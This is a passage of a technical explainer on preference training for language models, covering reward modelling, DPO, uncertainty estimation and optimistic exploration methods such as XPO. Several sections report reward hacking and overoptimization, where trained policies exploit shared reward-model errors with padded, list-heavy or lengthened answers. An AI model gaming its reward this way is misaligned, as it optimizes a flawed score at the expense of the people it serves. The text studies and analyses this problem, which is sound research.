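# Optimistic exploration, pessimistic regularization and human queries in language model preference training

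## How preference training works and where its uncertainty comes from

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model toward responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to follow instructions by imitating examples. Developers work from comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reached the public with ChatGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but fewer steps, followed in 2023. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as one part of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a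 program can check.

The comparisons cover only a small fraction of the responses a model can write. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the early standard, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. A reward estimated from such data is reliable for some responses and close to a guess for others. A training method can try responses with uncertain rewards because they may be better (optimism), avoid them because the estimates may be wrong (pessimism), or ask a person to compare them (a human query).

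### From a comparison to a reward

The training loop starts with a prompt, x. The language model is a policy, π, that gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x). Developers sample two responses, and a labeler picks the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The developers then update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

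The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other. The higher-reward response's chance rises to 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

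The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning until a zero point is set. The label records only which response the labeler preferred, and both may be wrong, so a "chosen" response is not necessarily good.

### From the reward to a policy

Maximizing the score alone would push the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

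maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over prompts and the responses that the policy produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over those responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimizing the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. The quantity to minimize then equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, minus log Z, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

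π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the reward model scores the rare one 2 points higher. With β = 1, the best policy produces the rare response 7% of the time. With β = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time. A smaller β also amplifies errors in the score. A one-point error multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and 55 when β = 0.25. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because it allows new behavior. But a small β also exposes the policy to overoptimization, in which training a policy to maximize a flawed score lowers its true quality.

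### Deriving the DPO loss

Computing Z(x) for a language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible response. Ordinary RLHF avoids this computation by using a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy step by step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the closed-form solution makes both the sampling and the separate reward model unnecessary. The derivation takes four steps.

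1. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract the reward of y₂ from that of y₁. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.
3. Put the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula: P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).
4. Replace π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

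With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the last step gives the DPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

In DPO, β log(π_θ / π_ref) is the implicit reward, so training still fits a reward model but stores it in the policy's probabilities. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

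The loss depends only on responses that appear in the data, and only on the gap between the preferred and rejected response in each pair. As Lambert describes, training often lowers the probability of both responses and lowers the rejected one further. The lost probability shifts to other responses, possibly ones that no labeler compared. How much harm this does in practice is not well known.

### Coverage

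Whether a dataset says anything useful about a policy depends on whether it contains the kind of response that the policy produces. For comparisons sampled from the reference policy, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

C is the probability ratio averaged over the responses of the policy in question. A policy identical to the reference has C = 1, and a larger value means worse coverage. In the two-response case, the policy that produces the rare response 7% of the time has C ≈ 1.4, and the one that produces it 97% of the time has C ≈ 94. Little data supports the second policy, since only about 20 of 1,000 comparisons sampled from the reference policy would pair the rare response with the common one.

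Theorists use such coefficients to state how many comparisons a method needs. For the better methods, this number grows with the C of the policy they are meant to match, while for others it grows with the largest C among all the policies they might output. With two responses and every policy allowed, that largest value is 100, even when the best policy is close to the reference. A method of the second kind can go wrong on a rare response it did not need to consider, because a few labels happened to favor that response.

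Papers define the coefficient differently. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines coverage for a pair of policies, since each comparison involves two responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines it on features, which are numerical descriptions of responses. This version can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio, because a label on one response also gives information about similar responses. Language models generalize across wordings, so raw ratios probably understate how much the data cover.

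### Fixed data and fresh data

In offline training, all comparisons are collected before the policy changes. During the reinforcement learning step of offline RLHF, the policy writes new responses, but the reward model scores them and no labeler sees them. Even unlabeled samples have some value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering all possible responses, while methods that sample from the policy during training need only partial coverage. A hybrid called HyPO therefore keeps DPO's loss on the old comparisons and computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy.

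Online training collects new comparisons during training. In each round of Xie and colleagues' protocol, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a labeler chooses between them, and the pair is added to the dataset that determines the next policy. Iterative training follows the same cycle but collects a large batch of pairs in each round and updates the policy fewer times. If nothing in the cycle favors uncertain responses, exploration is passive, so labelers see whatever the policy happens to sample.

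With human labelers, iterative training is usually the most that is practical. According to Lambert, a typical purchase of preference data runs for about six weeks, with a batch delivered each week. If training needs new labels after every update, they generally have to come from an AI judge. The term "on-policy" has also become loose in this field, and often means only that the responses come from the same family of models as the one being trained.

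Fresh comparisons can help a great deal even when exploration is passive. Kim and colleagues proved that each sufficiently large batch changes the policy so that its samples cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. In their setting, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error ε grows as C · ln(1/ε) with fresh data, and at least as C/ε² with a fixed dataset. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about twice as many fresh comparisons, but a hundred times as many comparisons from a fixed dataset. The proof assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly and that policies have a simple linear form. It also requires every batch to exceed a size threshold that depends on coverage, so the first batch must be very large if the initial policy almost never produces the good response.

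Preference training does not always use responses from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, were trained on pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The idea is that the contrast between the two responses matters more than who wrote them. Lambert still puts DPO and its relatives slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, and adds that the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

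### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

Poor coverage leaves the reward model ignorant, and more comparisons would cure that. This is epistemic uncertainty. Labels also vary for reasons that more data will not remove. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, uses a standard formula to separate the two. If p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response, and several reward models fit the data about equally well, then

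variance of the label = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is epistemic and the second is noise. If two reward models both estimate p at 50%, the variance is 0.25, all of it noise. If one estimates 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the variance still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic, and a few labels would show which model is closer. A 50% output from a single reward model could reflect either case.

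Human preference labels contain a lot of noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so repeated labeling averages out some of the noise. Some of it also comes from individuals judging inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These figures could easily be ten points off because the sample is so small, but they give no reason to treat one label as a settled opinion.

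Different people also want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labelers per pair. Preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a labeler could prefer either without being mistaken.

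A single Bradley-Terry score can't distinguish disagreement between people from a weak preference they all share. If 60% of people firmly want a short answer and 40% firmly want a long one, the fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.4, the same as if everyone leaned slightly toward the short one. The result can be worse in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one side of a disputed pair about as decisively as they did on pairs where labelers agreed. A system that instead mistakes disagreement for its own ignorance will keep sending disputed pairs to labelers and learn almost nothing from the answers.

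Some labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose only because the task requires a choice, and the usual pipeline counts these answers like any others. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct score, because the reward model becomes more confident in a mistake when labelers share it.

### One prompt and three responses

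A user pastes in a slow program and asks for a faster version. Response A fixes one inefficient line, Response B reorganizes the main loop, and Response C replaces the whole method with an unusual algorithm. The scores below are invented and are relative to a baseline response fixed at zero. The ranges show only epistemic uncertainty.

| Response | Estimated reward | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
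| B | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 1.6 | −0.4 to 3.6 |

A method that ignores the ranges picks B, which has the highest estimate. An optimistic method picks C because its range has the highest upper end, 3.6, while a pessimistic method picks A because its range has the highest lower end, 1.8.

In a human query, a labeler compares two responses. The formula that chooses the pair is called an acquisition rule, and one possible rule picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. *RewardUQ* finds the lower bound on the probability that one response is preferred to another by comparing the low end of the first response's reward range with the high end of the second's. The reverse comparison gives the upper bound. The probability is between 21% and 67% for A over B, between 14% and 93% for A over C, and between 11% and 97% for B over C. The last range is the widest, so the labeler is given B and C.

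## How a system estimates what it does not know about human preferences

A standard reward model outputs one score per response and no error range, so a developer who wants ranges like those in the table above must compute them separately. Some methods measure how far a response is from the responses people have compared. Others fit many reward models to the same comparisons and measure how much their scores differ. Two methods that need less computation use only the language model's own probabilities or samples.

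### Confidence ellipsoids on the last layer

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the last-layer embedding z. Its final layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights θ to get the score, r = θᵀz. If the developer treats the embedding as fixed, only the weights are uncertain, and they can be handled with a standard formula from linear regression. Let

H = λI + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ.

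The sum runs over all labeled comparisons, z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. The weights that remain plausible given the data form an ellipsoid around the fitted θ. It is narrow in directions where the labeled pairs differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed. Moving the weights anywhere inside the ellipsoid changes a response's score by at most b · u, where

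u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

and b grows with the confidence the developer wants. The error range is r ± b · u.

Suppose λ = 1 and each response has two features. In each of 99 labeled pairs, the two responses differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has u = 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has u = 1. Lowering u from 0.1 to 0.05 for the first response would take 300 more comparisons of the same kind.

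*RewardUQ* tests this version, which leaves out a weight that the full Bayesian formula gives each pair. Leaving out the weights lets a developer add new comparisons to H without recomputing the old terms. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build the matrix from individual embeddings instead of differences. They prove that the true reward lies within the range, up to a constant, if the network is infinitely wide. Their variant can be overconfident because it treats a feature shared by both responses in every pair as well covered, even though that feature cancels out of every comparison.

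The method takes little compute. The developer inverts the matrix once, and each new response then takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million when d = 4,096. A 7-billion-parameter model does about 7 billion multiplications to process a single token.

The formula's weakness is that it depends on the embedding. If the reward model maps a correct program and a subtly broken one to nearly the same point, the formula gives both the same small uncertainty. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, methods with a fixed embedding did much better with one from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with one from a general-purpose language model.

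### Ensembles of reward models

To build an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, using different random seeds and sometimes different resamples of the data. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation as the estimate of uncertainty. The models should agree where the labels are enough to determine which response people prefer, and differ elsewhere.

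Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores, so two ensemble members can predict the same choices while their scores for each response differ by ten points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member toward the same zero. According to *RewardUQ*, developers often overlook this step. Developers can also compare the members' predicted choice probabilities, which do not depend on the zero point.

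A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to train as one model, and all five must sit in memory during reinforcement learning. Low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, save memory, but each one still requires its own pass over every response. Training several small output networks, or heads, on one shared backbone (the main body of the language model) takes the least compute, because the backbone runs only once per response.

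### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an index, and its output varies with the index when the data do not determine the answer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Google DeepMind built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One head gives a point estimate of the reward. The model also has 100 pairs of small networks, each with a prior network whose random weights never change and a partner that learns. With index 0, the model uses the point estimate alone. With an index from 1 to 100, it adds the outputs of the corresponding pair.

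The fixed networks keep the ensemble diverse. Each partner learns to correct its random prior where labels contradict it. Where there are no labels, training doesn't push the partner to cancel the prior, so the 100 outputs stay spread out. In a plain ensemble of heads, diversity depends on the random starting weights, and training can erase that diversity.

After each batch of 64 comparisons, the system trains the point-estimate head and the backbone together, then freezes the backbone and trains the 100 partners. The extra networks together add well under 5% to the parameter count. The system uses the variance of the 100 predicted choice probabilities to pick which pair to send to the labeler.

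Simpler versions are common. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model and kept them diverse by penalizing movement away from their random starting weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also put an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone, and set each response's range at the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. All these designs are limited by the embedding, since every head receives the same one as input.

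### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data. At the largest size, the 25 resulting reward models had similar accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed picked the same summary more often, and they scored one another's picks too highly. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates its uncertainty.

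Separate pretraining helped but did not solve the problem. After training against the average score of five separately pretrained models, roughly half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All five models scored these changes highly, so disagreement among them could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data, and that epistemic neural networks may do the same.

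Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect of shared errors. Suppose the errors of J members each have variance σ², with an average correlation ρ between members. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four members and σ² = 1, raising the error correlation ρ from 0 to 0.56 raises the error variance of the ensemble's average from 0.25 to 0.67 and lowers the expected variance among members from 0.75 to 0.33. The average becomes less reliable, but the ensemble appears more certain because its members disagree less. A correlation of 0.56 is realistic, because four reward models in Afrin and Shihab's tests were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8.

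Analyzing the scores alone cannot correct an error that every member of the ensemble shares. If every member overrates a padded answer by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer were two points better and every member were right. Adding members doesn't help either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the members' shared average would produce, including any shared mistake.

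Finding an error that reward models share requires outside evidence, such as a human label or an answer that a program can check. Another reward model may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab scored responses with two held-out reward models from different families. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer.

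### The probability ratio as a proxy

If the labeled responses came from the reference policy, a high ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) can mean that little data supports the response. Computing this ratio requires no extra model, and DPO already does it. Many theoretical results on optimism and pessimism rely on the ratio's average, the coverage coefficient C.

The ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model has serious problems as a measure of uncertainty about that response. The ratio also encodes DPO's implicit reward, so a high value can mean either a well-tested good response or a lucky guess. If a thousand labelers confirm that a rare response is better, the uncertainty falls, but training pushes the ratio up. The ratio also depends on length. An average log-probability shift of 0.05 per token gives a ratio of about 7 for a 40-token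 response and about 485 million for a 400-token one.

The ratio also assumes that the labeled responses came from the reference policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they usually did not. Olmo 3's training pairs, for example, came from two Qwen models, so distance from the reference gives little information about which responses were labeled. Staying close to the reference is also not always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) once online training began.

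A DPO model can provide a more direct estimate through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the last-layer embedding. The developer computes the implicit reward under several random patterns and takes the standard deviation of the results. This takes little compute because most of the network runs only once, but Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout, like ensembles, to miss errors far from the data.

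### Disagreement among sampled answers

A developer can also sample several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. This requires a few extra generations but no training. Asghari and colleagues list it as a way to guide exploration, but the two works they cite study few-shot text tasks and chain-of-thought prompting (in which a model writes out its reasoning) rather than human preferences.

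The method suits questions with one short correct answer, because if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. It suits preference data less well, because good answers can differ. When asked to classify a comment's sentiment, Asghari and colleagues' model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a simple text comparison would count as disagreement. Two good poems on the same subject would differ far more. Even if a model recommends the gold necklace in all ten samples, that agreement is no evidence of how many people would prefer that answer.

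### How well the estimates track real error

Early evidence for ensemble uncertainty estimates was weak. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble uncertainty moderately predicted error on synthetic data, and did so better in larger ensembles. But choosing comparisons by that uncertainty brought no significant improvement on real human data.

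Later tests, mostly with simulated labelers, gave better results. Dwaracherla and colleagues checked whether their ensemble could separate ignorance from noise by scoring its predictions for several labels jointly. A firm estimate of 50% that a label will favor the first response gives the same prediction for a single label as an even split between estimates of 90% and 10%. But the probability that ten labels all favor the first response is 0.1% under the firm estimate and 17% under the split. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and an ordinary reward model did about equally well on single labels, but the ensemble did much better on joint predictions.

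Zhang, Ton and colleagues tracked the uncertainty estimates during PPO, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgments. The ellipsoid's uncertainty grew as the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the 13-billion-parameter model's scores grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models did not help. The comparison somewhat favors the ellipsoid, because it used a 7-billion-parameter model, which probably predicts preferences better.

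The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ*, which trained four kinds of estimator on one set of preference data and tested them on another. Predicted choice probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01. A range from 0 to 100% would pass the second test perfectly, so the researchers also scored how often the ranges of two responses did not overlap and were in the right order. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered most. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

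*RewardUQ* did not test the estimators inside a reinforcement learning loop, where selecting high-scoring responses makes errors worse. Suppose the scores of 32 equally good responses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top-scoring response is overrated by about one point on average. An error range that is accurate for a random response is too narrow for the one that training selects. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on this kind of error using 80 pairs of answers to math problems. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

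*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts error ranges on held-out data until they contain the recorded reward a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The ranges reflect noise and disagreement between people as well as epistemic uncertainty. The 90% guarantee holds for a new response only if it is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Restoring the guarantee would require new labels on responses from the current policy.

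## How optimistic bonuses change what an online learner generates

Online training collects new labels only on responses the current policy writes. If the policy almost never writes the best response, passive exploration can run for a long time without producing a label on it. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed nearly the same remedy within about a week: Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) and Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). Each method adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy. None computes an error range. When several policies fit the labels about equally well, the added term favors the one that implies the highest attainable reward.

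### How passive exploration misses a better response

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even with one prompt and two possible responses. Response a has a reward of 1 and response b a reward of 1/2, so a labeler who compares them picks a 62% of the time. The reference policy writes a with probability exp(−1/(8β)) and b otherwise. Online DPO, which refits the policy after each labeled pair, starts from this reference policy. With a probability that stays above a fixed constant however small β is, every policy it produces scores at least 1/8 below the best one for up to

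T = ½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. The score here is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

With β = 0.01, the reference policy generates response a about once in 268,000 responses, and the bound is about 134,000 rounds. Nearly every round pairs response b with itself. The two terms inside the DPO loss are then identical, so the loss is log 2 under every policy and its gradient is zero, which leaves the policy unchanged. After 134,000 rounds, the chance that no labeler has seen response a is still 37%. The best policy generates response a almost every time and scores 0.875, while the reference policy scores 0.5. Yet a majority vote over a hundred direct comparisons of the two responses would identify the better one about 99% of the time.

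The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that online DPO keeps the reference policy when every policy has the same loss. That is a fair assumption for a model trained by gradient descent, because the gradient is zero when all losses are equal. They extend the conclusion to offline and iterative DPO. Sampling from the current policy does not help if that policy never generates the response that matters.

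A better reference policy would solve this problem, but no reference policy is safe in general. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper adds a proof for K responses, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. Any reference policy gives some response a probability of at most 1/K. If that response is the good one, online DPO can miss it for K/2 rounds. The proof holds for K up to exp(1/(8β)).

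How much this matters in practice depends on β relative to the rewards. At β = 0.1 with the same two rewards, the bound is less than two rounds. If the rewards were 10 and 5 instead, it would be 134,000 again. The construction also rules out generalization, since the learner never receives a label that gives any information about a. But a language model might become more likely to write an unusual algorithm after labelers reward somewhat unusual ones. The result therefore shows that passive exploration has no general guarantee when β is small, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real training.

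### The XPO algorithm

XPO follows the same cycle as online DPO but changes the sampling and the loss. Each round has three steps.

1. For a prompt x, sample one response y from the current policy and one response ỹ from the reference policy.
2. Ask a labeler to choose between them, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy by minimizing, over all rounds i so far,

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ DPO lossᵢ(π).

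The optimism parameter α sets the strength of the bonus. After T rounds, the algorithm returns its best-scoring policy, and a developer can estimate the scores with held-out data. Setting α = 0 gives online DPO, except that one response in each pair still comes from the reference policy.

Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses in a pair from the current policy, instead of drawing one from the reference policy, can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses. DPO learns only from differences between the two responses, and a policy that has settled on one response will mostly produce pairs of identical responses. The second response can also come from another fixed policy, or from an earlier policy chosen at random. In the latter case, the bonus lowers the probability of responses the learner has already tried.

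### Why a low reference likelihood implies a high value

The added term contains no reward and no uncertainty estimate, so it is not obvious why it should count as optimism. The connection comes from the first step of the DPO derivation. For the best policy, π*, it rearranges to

β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x), where V*(x) = β log Z(x).

V* is the highest score that any policy can reach on the prompt. Rearranging the equation gives r − β log(π*/π_ref) = V*. The left side is the reward minus the penalty for a single response, and it is the same for every response. Its average over the best policy's responses is that policy's score, so that score is V*.

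Because the equation holds for every response, it also holds on average over responses from the reference policy:

V* = E_ref[r] − β E_ref[log π*] + β E_ref[log π_ref].

A learner doesn't know π*, but it can substitute any candidate policy π to get the optimal value that π implies. The terms E_ref[r] and E_ref[log π_ref] are the same for every candidate, so only −β E_ref[log π] varies. The candidate that gives reference responses the lowest average log-probability therefore implies the highest value, and minimizing α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) favors that candidate.

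The reference policy from the earlier example writes a common response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. Here, β is 0.25 and the common response has a reward of 0. If the rare response has a reward of 1, the best policy writes the common one 64% of the time and V* is 0.11. If the rare response has a reward of 2, the best policy writes the common one 3% of the time and V* is 0.86. A policy that almost never writes the common response would therefore be optimal only if another response were much better.

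The DPO part of the loss limits this effect. It rises when the policy moves probability to a response that labelers have rejected, but not when the policy moves it to one they have never compared. In the slow program example, the labels were consistent with any reward from −0.4 to 3.6 for the unusual algorithm, Response C. The bonus favors policies that treat its reward as about 3.6, so the learner generates Response C and a labeler can judge it.

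In the two-response problem, let β = 0.01 again, and let the learner choose between the reference policy and a policy π_a that would be optimal if a were half a point better than b. Round 1 almost certainly pairs b with itself, so the two policies have the same DPO loss. But log π(b) is close to 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under π_a, so any positive α breaks the tie in favor of π_a. A labeler then compares a with b in round 2. Without the bonus, that comparison would depend on a one-in-268,000 event.

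Now suppose that a is the worse response, with a reward of 0. Each comparison then adds about 0.09 more DPO loss to π_a than to the reference policy, while the bonus takes 37.5α off π_a's total in every round. With α = 0.001, the learner drops π_a when the labels go against it, returns to it as the bonus builds up, and in the long run writes the worse response in about 41% of rounds. With α = 0.0001, the figure is 4%. An optimistic learner therefore generates some bad responses to gain information, and with a fixed α it never stops doing so. In XPO's theorem, α is proportional to 1/√T, so the share of rounds that produce the worse response falls as the planned number of rounds, T, grows.

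### What the theorem guarantees

Let J_β(π) be a policy's score, π̂ the policy that XPO returns, and Π the set of policies that the learner can choose from. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

R_max is the range of the true reward, and V_max is the largest absolute value of the implicit reward that any policy in Π can assign. The theorem assumes that Π contains the best policy and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ignoring logarithms of T, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

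The important quantity is C_cov, the coverability of the policy set:

C_cov(Π) is the minimum over μ of the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) across all policies π in Π and all responses y.

Here μ is a single distribution over responses, chosen to cover every policy in the set as well as possible. The coverage coefficient C compares a policy with the reference policy, which may be a poor source of data. Coverability compares each policy with μ instead. In the two-response problem, a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 keeps every ratio at or below 2, so C_cov is at most 2. With the reference policy in place of μ, the largest ratio is about 268,000. This difference is why XPO's bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β), unlike online DPO's worst case.

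The proof starts by splitting a policy's shortfall into two parts. Write V̂(π) for the optimal value that policy π implies and r̂ for its implicit reward. Then

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = [V* − V̂(π)] + [E_π(r̂ − r) − E_ref(r̂ − r)].

The bonus reduces the left bracket by favoring policies whose implied value is at least as high as the true one. If this succeeds, the bracket is zero or negative, and any remaining shortfall must come from errors in the implicit reward. Those errors show up as a difference between the policy's responses and the reference policy's. XPO sends labelers pairs of these responses, so a policy that falls short generates data that reveals its errors. Coverability limits how many times the learner can encounter such errors before it has seen every kind of response that its policies favor.

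The bound is hard to apply to a real language model, partly because C_cov could be enormous. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the set gives each one. If training could make a model write any chosen ten-token response with certainty, and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, C_cov would be about 10⁴⁷. Xie and colleagues point out that C_cov can be far smaller when the policies are highly correlated or spread their probability widely. That is plausible for language models, which cannot change their answer to one prompt without changing many others, but it is hard to check.

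The number of comparisons also grows with e^(4R_max), which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 163,000 for a range of 3. Guarantees based on the Bradley-Terry model generally contain such a factor, because nearly every labeler picks a response that is much better, and the labels carry little information about the size of the gap. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss, but the bonus makes this problem non-convex even for simple policies, so gradient descent can stop at a suboptimal solution. Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to increase as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most. Later work proved that bonuses of this family can fail.

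The ICLR version adds a guarantee for collecting labels in large batches. The number of policy updates needed to reach a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², although the total number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε². Reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 would take about 10 times as many updates instead of 100 times. This suits human labeling, where batches arrive weekly.

### Two other routes to the same bonus

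VPO and SELM arrive at the same term by starting from a reward model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fit the reward by minimizing

ℓ(r) − α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons and J*(r) is the highest score that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The idea is decades old in control theory: among the models that fit the data, prefer the one in which the best outcome is better.

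For preference data, this objective has no minimum because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves ℓ unchanged but raises J* by 10. VPO rules out such shifts by choosing a calibration policy, π_cal, and allowing only reward functions that average zero over π_cal's responses.

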